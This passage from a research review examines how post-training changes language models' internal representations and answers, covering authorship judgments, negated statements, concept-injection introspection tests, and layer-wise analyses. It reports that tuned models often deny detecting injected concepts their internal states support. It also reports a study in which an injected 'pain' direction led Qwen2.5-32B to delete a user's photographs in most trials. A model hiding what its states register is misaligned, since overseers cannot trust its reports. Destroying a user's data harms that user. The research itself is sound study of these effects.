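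Three of the families have public checkpoints from each stage of post-training, and most of the change occurred during SFT. On the textbook summaries, SFT lowered Apertus's d′ from 0.43 to −0.04, and the later stages barely changed it. OLMo 2's d′ fell from −0.12 to −0.50 after SFT and ended at −0.44. OLMo 3 Instruct was an exception on the chats, where its d′ fell only at the DPO stage.

### From underweighting to overweighting a stated base rate

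Laubrock also told the models what share of the texts an AI had written. At 20%, the odds that a text is AI-written are 1 to 4 before anyone reads it, and at 80% they are 4 to 1. When the stated share rises from 20% to 80%, an ideal observer who trusts it would multiply the odds for every text by 16, which adds ln 16, or 2.77, to the log-odds.

The base models added only 0.18 to 1.40. After post-training, five of the six models added between 3.67 and 10.93, which is more than the ideal amount, while OLMo 3 Think added 1.21, which is less. In Gemma 3 12B, the same change of wording multiplied the odds of "AI" by about 1.6 before post-training and by more than 50,000 after it. The shift was also similar across all texts in the base models, as it would be for the ideal observer, but it varied considerably from text to text in most tuned models.

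The tuned models overreact partly because their scores are more extreme in general. Their scores for texts of the same kind had standard deviations of 0.61 to 2.89, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the base models. Measured against that spread, the base rate shifted scores by 0.9 to 3.3 standard deviations in the base models and 2.0 to 5.3 in the tuned models. The base rate's relative weight rose in five families and fell in OLMo 3 Think. Wording also affected the shift, which fell from 10.65 to 5.61 in tuned Gemma 3 4B when the sentence gave the human share first.

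The same manipulation tests whether d′ and the criterion measure separate things. Raising the stated share moved the criterion towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at either share. The value of d′ changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. The separation is good but imperfect, since 0.14 is not negligible next to an average post-training effect of 0.34.

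### Early weights and late positions

To locate the change, Laubrock joined layers from the base and SFT versions of two 32-layer models (stitching) and copied internal states between the versions at chosen positions in the prompt (patching). The table gives d′ on the textbook summaries.

| Model | Apertus 1.5 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.43 | −0.12 |
| SFT | −0.04 | −0.50 |
| SFT with early layers from base | 0.59 (8 layers) | −0.01 (16 layers) |
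| Base with early layers from SFT | −0.50 (8 layers) | −0.48 (6 layers) |
| SFT with base states after the text, layer 16 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Base with SFT states after the text, layer 16 | −0.42 | −0.61 |

A hybrid's sensitivity mostly matched that of the version that supplied its early layers. If post-training had changed only the final step, the upper layers would have determined the sensitivity. On the chats, using base layers early in the hybrid largely removed the effect of SFT, but using only the first eight SFT layers was not enough to produce it.

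In the standard prompt, the question and the cue "Antwort:" (answer) come after the text. In the patching experiment, copying the layer 16 states at these later positions transferred the whole difference between the versions, while copying the states of the text itself changed almost nothing. This is compatible with the stitching result, because the early layers process the question and the cue as well as the text, so changes to these layers' weights can alter how the later positions take up information from the text.

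The pattern was less consistent below the middle of the network. In OLMo 2, the text states had no effect at any of the 12 layers tested. In Apertus, when Laubrock copied SFT states into the base model, the text states carried 22% to 46% of the difference at layers 2 to 12. States at the instruction before the text contributed in both models. From layer 14 onwards, the text states no longer had an effect, but by then later positions had already received information from the text in lower layers. A null result at layer 16 therefore can't show that the text's representation had been the same all along.

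The results were even less clear when the question came before the text. The layer 16 states at the text positions still had little effect, but the states at the few positions after the text transferred the whole difference in only one of four tests. In the other three, they transferred 42% to 49% of it.

Some hybrids also behaved like neither parent model. Apertus with its first eight layers from the SFT model and the rest from the base model scored −0.50, far below the −0.04 of the SFT model it was expected to resemble. With only the first layer from the SFT model, it scored 0.73, better than either parent. On the textbook summaries, 10 of 36 hybrids scored reliably outside the range of their parents. In a control task about general facts, hybrids stayed within 0.08 of that range, so stitching doesn't disrupt every judgment. But the judgments in that task were far from chance, so a small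 disturbance was less likely to reorder the items. Stitching is therefore good evidence that early weights can carry the change, but it is less informative about how much they normally contribute.

At the text positions, a probe trained on one version of the model worked almost as well on the other, with average losses of at most 0.15 in d′. Many of these probes were at their maximum, which would hide a change, but on the chats, where they were not, the largest loss was 0.16. At the last position, average losses reached 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. Even new probes trained on the tuned model decoded authorship less well there in four of the six families, on at least one set of texts. Post-training had therefore reorganized the states that produce the answer and, in some models, made them less informative.

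Adding a direction that identifies a concept can also make the model express that concept less. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes directions in the outputs of attention heads that align with examples of a concept but suppress it when added to the model's states. In 6 of 17 authorship tests, Laubrock similarly found that pushing the final state towards that of AI texts made the answer "human" more likely. This result adds little independent evidence, because the direction runs between the average states for human and AI texts, and the model already produces inverted scores from those states.

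### Negated statements and a repaired readout

Nobody outside the study can repeat the authorship tests on the same texts, because the texts are confidential, are under copyright or lack the students' consent to publication. Laubrock therefore added a task in which the same models judged whether statements were true or false, using public data from *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023). The data are 748 pairs of true and false negated statements about cities, such as the true statement "The city of Bokaro is not in China". A d′ of 4.54, the highest possible with this set, means that all or nearly all pairs were in the right order.

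| Model | Answer, base | Answer, SFT | Answer, tuned | Probe, base | Probe, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | none released | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.34 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | none released | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 | 4.54 | 4.31 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | none released | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

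Probes decoded the truth of these statements almost perfectly in every model, but the answers of four base models reflected it poorly. Post-training fixed this in all four, though the Gemma results are less certain because those base models put only about a fifth to a quarter of their probability on "True" and "False" together. The answers of the Qwen3 and OLMo 3 base models already reflected the truth well, and OLMo 3's answers became slightly worse after post-training.

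The OLMo 2 and Apertus base models both answered "False" almost every time, but their scores differed. OLMo 2 had only a weak tendency to rank true statements above false ones. Apertus ranked a false statement above a true one about 73% of the time, and changing the threshold could not fix that.

The association between a city and its country probably explains much of this. Marks and Tegmark found that after "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the statement false. The probability of a statement correlated with its truth at 0.85 for affirmative statements and −0.63 for negated ones. A signal that two things belong together therefore works as a truth signal only in statements without "not".

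Laubrock tested for such a signal by training a probe on affirmative statements and applying it to negated ones. In the base models, the probe ranked the negated statements in the wrong order, with a d′ of −1.28 in OLMo 2 and −1.43 in Apertus. After SFT, the same procedure gave 0.69 and 3.05. The base models' answers may have followed the association and ignored the negation, although Laubrock did not check this statement by statement. The reversal also means that SFT changed the states at the answer position, even though a probe trained on negated statements could decode the truth before and after SFT.

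Intervention results from other models support the idea that a model can process negation correctly and still answer wrongly. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced errors on negation questions to late-layer attention that promotes simple shortcuts. Removing those attention modules greatly improved accuracy, which would be hard to explain if the models had not processed the negation correctly elsewhere.

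Stitching experiments located the repair in the middle layers of OLMo 2 and Apertus. Hybrids that took their first 8 layers from the base model and the rest from the SFT model kept the full repair, but those that took their first 16 from the base model lost all of it. In all four models that Laubrock traced, the states after the statement carried most or all of the repair from about the middle of the network onwards.

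The four models differed in where the repair first appeared. In OLMo 2, copying only the SFT model's states for the statement into the base model at layer 12 raised d′ from 0.34 to 2.59, which is 82% of the difference between the versions. The base model's upper layers could process these states correctly, so SFT had improved the states that reach those layers. The effect was almost as large when the statement came before the question, so SFT had changed how OLMo 2 encodes a negated statement regardless of the task. The same kind of exchange transferred at most 45% of the repair in Gemma 3 12B, 23% in Apertus and 19% in Gemma 3 4B. "Misread" describes the Apertus base model fairly well, but most of the repair in OLMo 2 came from a change in representation.

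Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found that the direction separating true from false statements was very similar before and after post-training in the Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B families. Copying internal states from the base model into the tuned model almost always transferred a true-or-false judgment, but copying them the other way often failed. They infer that tuned models still use the old representations and also develop new ones. The OLMo 2 results show that a base model can sometimes use the new ones too.

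Post-training changed the answers much less for affirmative statements about diverse facts. The OLMo 2 base model's answers already reached a d′ of 1.79 on these statements, not far below its probe's 2.15, so a better readout could recover little additional information.

### Training data can set the direction of the readout

Post-training may have repaired one judgment and harmed the other because of what the SFT data contained. Laubrock searched the 939,344 conversations in OLMo 2's SFT data and found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true or false, but none to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text. A sample of the Apertus data gave a similar result. The search could have missed unusual wordings, and it can't show which examples caused either change.

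Hotel reviews fit this explanation only loosely. Probes separated genuine reviews from invented ones with a d′ of 2.5 to 3.0, while the d′ of the models' answers ranged from 0.00 to 0.86, and Laubrock found no examples of the task in the SFT data. Post-training largely removed a shared tendency to judge positive reviews as genuine in most models, but it improved the answers of only two, worsened those of one, and changed the others little.

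A direct test compared five fine-tuned versions of the OLMo 2 base model. All five were trained on the same 20,000 ordinary conversations, and four were also each trained on about 2,000 judgments of German news texts. For three of those four, the judgments concerned authorship, with labels that were correct for one version, random for another, and based on a stereotype that called the more formal texts AI for the third. For the fourth, the judgments concerned topic, which is unrelated to authorship. The table shows each version's d′ for authorship, averaged over three training runs.

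| Test texts | Conversations only | Correct labels | Stereotype | Random labels | Topic question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New texts from the training source | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.35 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.32 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Chats | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.21 | 0.04 |

Training on correct labels greatly improved the answers on newspaper segments and textbook summaries, although other models had written the AI texts in those sets. On the chats, the same training made the answers worse than chance. Training on random labels or on the topic question had no similar effects, so practice with the format can't explain either result. Training on the stereotype's labels also improved the answers on the textbook summaries, where the AI texts were in fact more formal. Its other effects were less reliable,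 and the labels also happened to vary with text length, topic and the model that wrote the text.

The model's failure on the chats is consistent with the earlier finding that news probes rank them in the wrong order. If training on news taught the model to use features of AI-written news, its scores for individual chats should follow those of a news probe. Laubrock trained such a probe on the original base model and found that its scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the model's answers after training on correct labels, compared with 0.04 after training on random ones. A word-frequency classifier trained on the same news reached 0.32 and added almost nothing after controlling for the probe. The trained model's answers therefore followed features that the base model already represented and that simple word counts did not fully capture.

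This fine-tuning changed little about how the model represented the texts. Probes trained on the base model kept nearly all their accuracy at the text positions of the fine-tuned models, and new probes still decoded the authorship of the chats with a d′ of 1.32, compared with 1.42 before. At the answer position, the base-model probes transferred much less well after fine-tuning on correct labels. They also lost accuracy there after fine-tuning on random labels, even though that barely changed the answers, so the amount of internal change does not predict the effect on the judgment.

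These experiments show that a small amount of labelled data can set the direction of a readout, but do not identify what caused the decline in the official models. Training on ordinary conversations alone left OLMo 2's answers close to those of its base model, while the official SFT lowered d′ to about −0.5 on the newspaper segments and textbook summaries. The official training updated all the weights on the full dataset, whereas Laubrock used about 2% of the conversations and trained only small added matrices.

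## Models that deny detecting a concept placed in their activations

In concept injection, researchers add a vector for a concept such as "bread" to a model's internal states and ask whether it detects anything. They therefore know that the concept is present, whereas with survey questions and authorship judgments they have to infer what the states contain. Some tuned models answer "no" although their later intermediate layers favour "yes". Post-training seems to suppress the correct answer in these models, but comparisons with base models suggest that it also gives them the ability to answer correctly.

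### How concept injection works

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) introduced a test of whether Anthropic's Claude models can detect a concept placed in their activations. To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations at the end of a request to talk about bread and subtracted the average activations from requests about other words. In a second prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. While the model processed this prompt, Lindsey added the vector to its activations at one layer. Weak injections often had no effect on the answer, and very strong ones produced garbled text.

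An answer counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept. If the vector had already made it write about the concept, it could have inferred the injection from its own words. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. Neither reported an injection in 100 trials without one.

As with the authorship judgments, the rate of "yes" answers alone is little evidence of detection. A model detects injections if it answers "yes" more often with an injection than without one. Detection in this sense implies nothing about whether the model has experiences.

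Lindsey's results already suggested that post-training can both help and hinder detection. No base model performed better than its false alarms would predict. Some older Claude models did worse than variants that had the same pretraining but whose post-training discouraged refusals, though several of those variants also gave many false alarms.

### A "yes" that fades in the final layers

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a tuned model with 64 layers. They added the concept vector in layers 21 to 42 while the model processed an opening message and a fixed reply, then removed it. Next they asked the model about an injection, started its answer with "The answer is", and measured the probability of "yes" as the next token. As a transformer reads text, it stores keys and values at each position for attention to use later. Because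 the text was identical with and without the injection, and the vector was removed before the question, the injection could affect the answer only through these stored keys and values.

When the prompt described the procedure accurately, injecting the concept raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. The logit lens showed a much larger effect in earlier layers. Trials with and without an injection began to differ around layer 48 and differed most around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100% with an injection. That probability then fell sharply in the last two or three layers.

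Adding a document to the prompt brought some of this signal into the output. The document explained how information from earlier positions can reach later ones and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With the document in the prompt, the probability of "yes" was 39.9% when a concept was injected and 0.8% when none was. Injection multiplied the odds of "yes" by about 1.5 without the document and by about 82 with it. If the document had only made "yes" more likely in general, this multiple would have stayed roughly the same. The multiples are approximate because the probabilities are averages over nine concepts.

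The model's states also contained some information about which concept the experimenters had injected. They gave the model a shuffled, numbered list of the nine concepts and used the logit lens to read the probabilities of the digits. They then measured the mutual information between the chosen number and the injected concept, which ranges from 0 bits for guessing to 3.17 bits (log₂ 9) for perfect identification. The result was 0.61 bits without the document and 1.05 bits with it, and it also dropped in the final layers. Accuracy varied widely between concepts. With the document, the model chose "programming" in 99.7% of the trials where it was the injected concept and "truth" in 95.6%, but it almost never identified "bread", and "programming" and "truth" made up 75% of all its choices.

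*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found a similar late drop in two much larger tuned models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. In trials where these models coherently answered "no", injection often raised the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers by a factor of 10 to 1,000. Injection lowered that ratio on ordinary questions whose answer is "no".

These results show internal support for "yes". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not intervene on the final layers, so they have not shown what causes the drop or that preventing it would change the answer.

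### Testing for a general shift towards "yes"

An injection could make "yes" more likely regardless of the question. To test this, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked 34 control questions of four kinds. The table gives the largest change that injection caused in the average probability of "yes" when the prompt described the procedure accurately.

| Kind of question | Example | Largest change, in percentage points |
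|---|---|---|
| Clearly "no" | Can humans breathe underwater without equipment? | under 0.2 |
| Clearly "yes" | Is the Earth a planet? | under 0.2 |
| No agreed answer | Does pineapple belong on pizza? | 8.0 |
| "No", but often mistaken | Do snakes have eyelids? | 25.8 |
| About the injection | Do you detect an injected thought? | 39.1 |

Questions with clear answers are weaker controls than questions without an agreed answer, because a general push toward "yes" could go unnoticed when the model is nearly certain of its answer. Raising "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9% requires an increase of 4.4 in its log-odds. The same increase would raise a probability of 0.001% only to 0.08%, but it would move a truly undecided model from 50% to 99%. The answers to questions that people often get wrong shifted considerably, and under some prompts they shifted more than the answer to the question about injection.

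Random vectors of the same size, used as a further control, raised "yes" on the injection question by an average of 0.24 points, compared with 21.1 for concept vectors. Disturbing the states is therefore not enough to produce the effect.

The objection does hold for some smaller models. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) compared logits instead of probabilities in Llama-3.1-8B and found that injection pushed the model toward "yes" as much on factual questions as on the question about injection. The paper notes that larger models may differ.

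Lederman and Mahowald used control questions that closely resembled the injection prompt. At one setting where Qwen3-235B seemed to detect injections well, it also answered in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections into itself more often than it gave either of these answers, but at many other layers it was just as likely to report an injection into a different model as into itself.

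Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, marked ten positions in a prompt and injected a concept at one of them or at none. They then asked for the label of the affected position or "none", rather than a yes-or-no answer. Three tuned models with 4 to 12 billion parameters chose the right position in 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing. They correctly answered "none" in 63% to 89% of trials without an injection. A push towards "yes" can't identify a position, so this is good evidence that the models' answers depended on the injection itself. These results cover only the 300 concepts that each model located best, so performance on arbitrary concepts would probably be lower.

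They also found that some attention heads affect whether a model reports a position, while one or two heads in a later layer help select which position it reports. Resetting the first group could suppress the answer even when the later heads still supplied the position. The network can therefore contain the information needed for a correct answer while another part of it prevents the model from giving that answer.

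### What changes between the base and tuned models

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest three explanations for the late drop in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B but do not test them. Post-training may have penalized claims of unusual abilities or self-awareness. Pretraining may have made "yes" unlikely, because little text describes an AI that can examine its own states. Or the question may be so unfamiliar that the model falls back on "no".

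The most direct test of the first explanation is to compare base and tuned versions of a model. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with other models in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. For Gemma 3 27B, they also tested a tuned version whose refusal mechanism they had weakened.

| Version of Gemma 3 27B | "Yes" with injection | "Yes" without injection |
|---|---|---|
| Base | about 40% | 42.3% |
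| Tuned | 10.8% | 0% |
| Tuned, with refusal weakened | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The base model often answered "yes", but no more often with an injection than without one. The tuned model detected some injections and never gave a false alarm. The experimenters measured its 10.8% detection rate with a fairly weak injection because the version with weakened refusal became less coherent at higher strengths. At twice that strength, the ordinary tuned model's detection rate was 38.2 percentage points above its false-alarm rate.

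Weakening refusal may have revealed an ability the tuned model already had. In signal detection theory, a detection rate of 63.8% and a false-alarm rate of 7.3% correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.8. A model with the same sensitivity but a stricter criterion, which answered "yes" to only 10.8% of injections, would give false alarms about 0.1% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from zero. Refusal training could therefore have made the tuned model more reluctant to answer "yes" without making its internal states less informative. The base model's sensitivity is close to zero, so a change of criterion can't explain its failure.

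The scoring may make the base model look slightly worse than it is. The language model that judged the answers counted garbled replies as "no", so any injections that garbled the base model's output would have lowered its rate of "yes" answers.

Internal measurements also point to a difference between the base and tuned models. Macar and colleagues found "gate" features in the tuned model's feed-forward networks that promote "no" and are often most active when there is no injection. An injection activates many features in earlier layers, which suppress the gates and allow a "yes". When the experimenters reset the strongest gates to the levels they have without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The main gate responded to injections much less clearly in the base model, but it still responded in the tuned model after the experimenters weakened refusal. The tuned model's default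 "no" therefore comes partly from features that help it detect injections, and these are separate from the refusal mechanism that makes it miss them.

Weakening refusal also improved detection in four other tuned models, by very different amounts. Macar and colleagues then trained all five models on preference pairs that favored affirming some functional counterpart to human internal states over denying it. Detection improved in every model while false alarms stayed near zero. Training on emotional language instead caused many false alarms, and training on tentative language had no effect. The improvement therefore came from countering the tendency to deny such states, and isn't evidence that the models have the functional counterparts they learned to affirm.

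### The stage at which detection appears

Among the public checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 32B, the DPO version was the first to detect some injected concepts with almost no false alarms. The earlier base and SFT versions both gave many false alarms and did not detect injections.

To find out why, Macar and colleagues trained the SFT checkpoint further on 5,000 preference pairs, using several objectives. The table shows the rate of "yes" answers with an injection minus the rate without one.

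| Further training of the SFT checkpoint | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| SFT on the preferred answers | −13.5 |
| SFT on the preferred answers with a KL penalty | −15.6 |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO without a reference model | +12.8 |
| DPO with preferences assigned at random | +0.6 |
| DPO with preferences reversed | −21.8 |

The model had to learn to favour better answers over worse ones. Imitating the preferred answers was not enough, and neither was staying close to the starting model. The subject of the answers mattered much less. DPO on mathematics pairs alone gave a difference of +7.8 points, and DPO on code pairs alone gave +8.3, so the training didn't need examples about a model's internal states.

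This training produced a modest ability. After standard DPO, the model both reported an injection and named the concept in only 7.0% of trials. Raising the DPO setting β from 0.1 to 0.5 removed the effect. When the experimenters applied DPO to the Gemma base model, the difference reached at most 4.6 points, far below the official tuned model's 38.2. The experimenters don't know how preference training creates the detection mechanism.

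One part of post-training gives these models the ability to detect an injected concept, and another part teaches a habit that hides much of that ability. A tuned model can therefore suppress an informed answer that its base model could not have given. Comparing token probabilities alone would miss this, because they don't show whether an answer depends on the injection. The Gemma base model's "yes" carried no information about whether there was an injection, so its fall from 42.3% to 0% after tuning, measured without an injection, was not the loss of an informed answer. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not test the base model of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, so it is unknown whether the late drop in that model has the same origin.

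### Dependence on the prompt

Small changes to the prompt can create or remove the effect. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues combined four descriptions of the procedure with six document options, one of which was no document. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the probability of "yes" with an injection and of "no" without one, so guessing scores 50%. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 50.1% with an accurate description and no document. Its highest score was 84%, when the prompt vaguely asked whether some concept seemed particularly salient and the document was meaningless filler text. The vague question is also easier, since a model could answer it from the concept's lingering influence without detecting an intervention.

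The explanatory document had the opposite effect in Llama-3.3-70B. It lowered balanced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, because false alarms rose to 97%. These figures imply that the model answered "yes" in about 73% of trials with an injection, less often than in trials without one. In Qwen2.5-72B the document raised accuracy from 55% to 88.6%, but other documents worked about as well, including ones unrelated to AI. Explaining how transformers work is therefore not a general way to bring out a suppressed answer.

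What the models detect is also uncertain. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but nothing was injected into its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these prompts as injections. Even when the models could choose between a manipulated prompt, an injection and no intervention, they failed to distinguish manipulated prompts from injections. They may have been responding to anything unusual. Lederman and Mahowald's results fit this account, since 74.8% of the wrong concepts that Qwen3-235B named were "apple", whatever the experimenters had injected.

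Singh and colleagues argue that detecting something unusual does not establish introspection, which in their strong sense requires a model to represent facts about its own representations. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues do not claim to have shown introspection of this kind. A model can suppress an answer without it, because "yes" can be correct and have internal support even if the network only registers that something is out of place.

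### Injected pain states that models do not report

One null result limits how far these findings generalize. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) injected a direction that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other states. "Pain" is only a label for the direction, not a claim about feeling. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B did neutral tasks during the injection, then answered questions about whether anything had changed. Because the injection altered what the models wrote, Ferrara also showed them the same altered text without the injection.

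Almost nothing in the reports went beyond what this text revealed. In the two smaller models, the excess was below 2.5 percentage points in 106 of 108 conditions covering pain, sadness and fear. Qwen2.5-32B never named the injected pain in 2,880 trials. Keeping the injection active during the question and answer did not change the conclusion.

The injected state was still present at the position where the report begins. A probe there distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy, compared with 58% to 77% from the altered text alone. The state also affected behaviour. When Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials with the pain direction and 16% to 29% with the sadness direction.

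A habit of denial does not seem to explain this failure to report pain. Ferrara repeated the tests with an added component that earlier researchers had trained to stop models from denying feelings. With this component, Qwen2.5-7B responded to one wording by reporting a pattern "with no emotional character" in 90% to 96% of trials, whether or not there was an injection, but it never reported pain. In Gemma 3 27B, by contrast, weakening refusal greatly improved detection. The models, injected directions and methods of reducing denial all differed, so the two studies don't show which difference explains the contrasting results.

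There is also little evidence that these models computed the answer "pain" before giving another one. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, injecting "pain" barely changed the log-probability of the "pain" option at the output, while injecting "ocean" raised the log-probability of the "ocean" option by 2.22. Ferrara trained models to report injected states correctly on every new task, but they correctly named at most 6% of directions they hadn't been trained on, even when the question used the same wording as in training. The training seems to have supplied much of the link between a particular state and its name. Pain was represented in these models and affected their choices, but the evidence doesn't show that they suppressed a report of it.

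## Which layers and internal representations post-training changes

A base model and its tuned version usually differ most near the output, but the late layers often depend on changes that training made in earlier layers. The common claims that post-training changes only the last layers or leaves the model's internals intact are therefore not true in general. In the models that researchers have compared, factual knowledge and the retrieval of answers survive post-training well, while refusal and the processing of a user's message change considerably.

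### The largest changes and the most useful ones

In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared base and SFT versions of OLMo 2 and Mistral models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. One of their measures, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares two models by how similar each model's states are for every pair of texts in a set. A score of 1 means these patterns of similarity match, even if one model's states are a rotated version of the other's. In OLMo 2 32B, which has 64 layers, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 in the final layer. The distance between the two models' average states was below 1 in most layers but exceeded 12 at the end.

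This pattern could arise even if earlier layers also changed, because a difference that an early layer introduces can persist in the residual stream and grow as later layers add to it. The states in both versions also become much larger over roughly the last fifth of the layers, which increases the distance between their averages even if the proportional difference stays the same.

The attention weights also changed most in the top layers. But when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models by training small added matrices, accuracy on grade-school mathematics was 37.5% with matrices only in the middle layers and 28% with matrices in every layer. Performance was worse when they restricted the matrices to the bottom or top fifth of the layers. Similarly, *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (2025) found that weight changes grow towards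 the upper layers, while changes in the middle layers correlate most strongly with better performance, so the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance.

He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, found that post-training changes weights throughout the network. They wrote each weight matrix as W = UΣVᵀ, where V holds its input directions, U its output directions, and Σ the singular values, which set how strongly the matrix stretches each direction. They mainly compared a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for mathematics with two post-trained versions of it. Post-training multiplied the main singular values by nearly the same factor in every layer and rotated each matrix's input and output directions in almost the same way. A different base model with the same architecture didn't show this uniform scaling. These results are evidence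 against the idea that post-training changes only the last layers, but they don't show which layers a particular answer depends on.

### Crossing early states with late layers

A more direct test is to check whether the tuned late layers still work when they receive the base model's states. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, gave a base model and its tuned version the same plain-text prompt and let them write until their top tokens first differed. Call the tuned model's token t⁺ and the base model's token t⁻. Zhou split each network at about 60% of its depth and ran all four combinations of early states U and late layers L, measuring the margin

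Y(U, L) = logit(t⁺) − logit(t⁻)

With B for base and T for tuned, the effect of replacing the base late layers with the tuned ones is

Δ_B = Y(U_B, L_T) − Y(U_B, L_B) after base states

Δ_T = Y(U_T, L_T) − Y(U_T, L_B) after tuned states

The interaction is the difference between these effects, C = Δ_T − Δ_B. If post-training had changed only the late layers, the two sets of early states would be identical and C would be zero. A positive C means the late layers' changes work better after the tuned model's early computation.

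Across five pairs of models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the tuned late layers added an average of 0.759 logits after base states and 2.439 after tuned states. The effect after base states was 31% as large, and the difference between the two effects (the interaction) was 1.680. The table combines these means with invented starting margins of −1.0 and −0.6.

| | Base late layers | Tuned late layers | Effect of tuned late layers |
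|---|---|---|---|
| Base early states | −1.000 | −0.241 | 0.759 |
| Tuned early states | −0.600 | 1.839 | 2.439 |

In this example, the tuned model's token scores higher than the base model's token only when both the early states and the late layers come from the tuned model. Using only the tuned late layers changes the margin between the two tokens by 0.759, and using only the tuned early states changes it by 0.4. Using both changes it by 2.839, so the remaining 1.680 comes from their interaction.

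The interaction was positive in all five families, from 1.253 for Llama-3.1-8B to 2.534 for Mistral-7B. It was also positive wherever Zhou split the networks, from 40% of the depth (1.667) to just before the final block (0.340), so even the final block's changes had more effect when the layers before it were also changed. Inserting the tuned late layers made t⁺ the top token in 22.3% of cases when they received base states and 51.3% when they received tuned states.

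The averages would also fit if mixing two models disrupted the computation so much that the hybrids had no preference between the tokens. In that case, all three reported figures would follow if the base model favoured its own token by 0.759 and the tuned model favoured its own by 2.439, and the interaction would show only that the tuned model is more confident. Zhou ruled out one simple kind of mismatch by rotating one model's states to fit the other's, which left the interaction almost unchanged (1.609 before and 1.615 after), but subtler disruption remains possible. The measurements also cover only single tokens at points where the models disagree, so they don't show how a hybrid would write a whole answer.

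### Some late changes work on base states

The size of the interaction depends on the training. Zhou compared seven models that developers had made from the same base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and added two versions with further pretraining on specialist text. Zhou gave all of them the same 1,400 prompts.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Interaction, in logits |
|---|---|
| OpenMath2 (fine-tuned on mathematics) | −0.54 |
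| Further pretraining on code | 0.00 |
| Further pretraining on biomedical text | 0.02 |
| Tulu after SFT | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation | 1.39 |
| Meta's Instruct version | 1.57 |
| Hermes-3 | 1.65 |
| Tulu after DPO | 1.73 |
| Tulu, final version | 2.20 |

On mathematics prompts, OpenMath2's late layers increased the margin by 3.43 logits when they received the base model's states and by 3.28 when they received OpenMath2's own, so a large change in the late layers can have almost the same effect on either. This strongly supports the idea that the late layers are responsible for the change in this model on this task. The early layers may also have changed, but the late layers did not need those changes to increase the margin.

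Further pretraining on code and on biomedical text improved the models' predictions in those fields by nearly 5% but produced almost no interaction on the general prompts. The interaction in the biomedical model was 0.28 on biomedical prompts. A test on general prompts can therefore miss a dependence specific to what the model learned.

These models differ in their data, training methods and amount of training, so the table can't show what causes the dependence. To isolate one possible cause, Zhou fine-tuned pairs of models to answer in four formats: plain text, two kinds of markup, and reversed text. One model in each pair learned from ordinary instructions, while the other learned from data in which a made-up code such as "DAX" replaced each instruction. The problems, target answers and number of training steps were identical, and every model followed the requested format at least 99.8%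 of the time.

Using new codes instead of ordinary instructions raised the interaction by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B. The interaction increased in all six pairs of training runs, by between 2.09 and 9.50 logits. A likely reason is that the base model's early layers already represent what an ordinary instruction asks for, whereas a new code has no meaning until the model is trained on it. In Llama, however, the interaction was negative in all three runs with ordinary instructions and in two of the three with codes, so learning a new code does not always make late layers work better on their own model's states.

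Two models can therefore produce the same answers after different internal changes. This is consistent with Laubrock's stitching experiments, in which early layers could carry changes in authorship judgments and middle layers repaired judgments of negated statements.

### Knowledge and answer retrieval mostly persist

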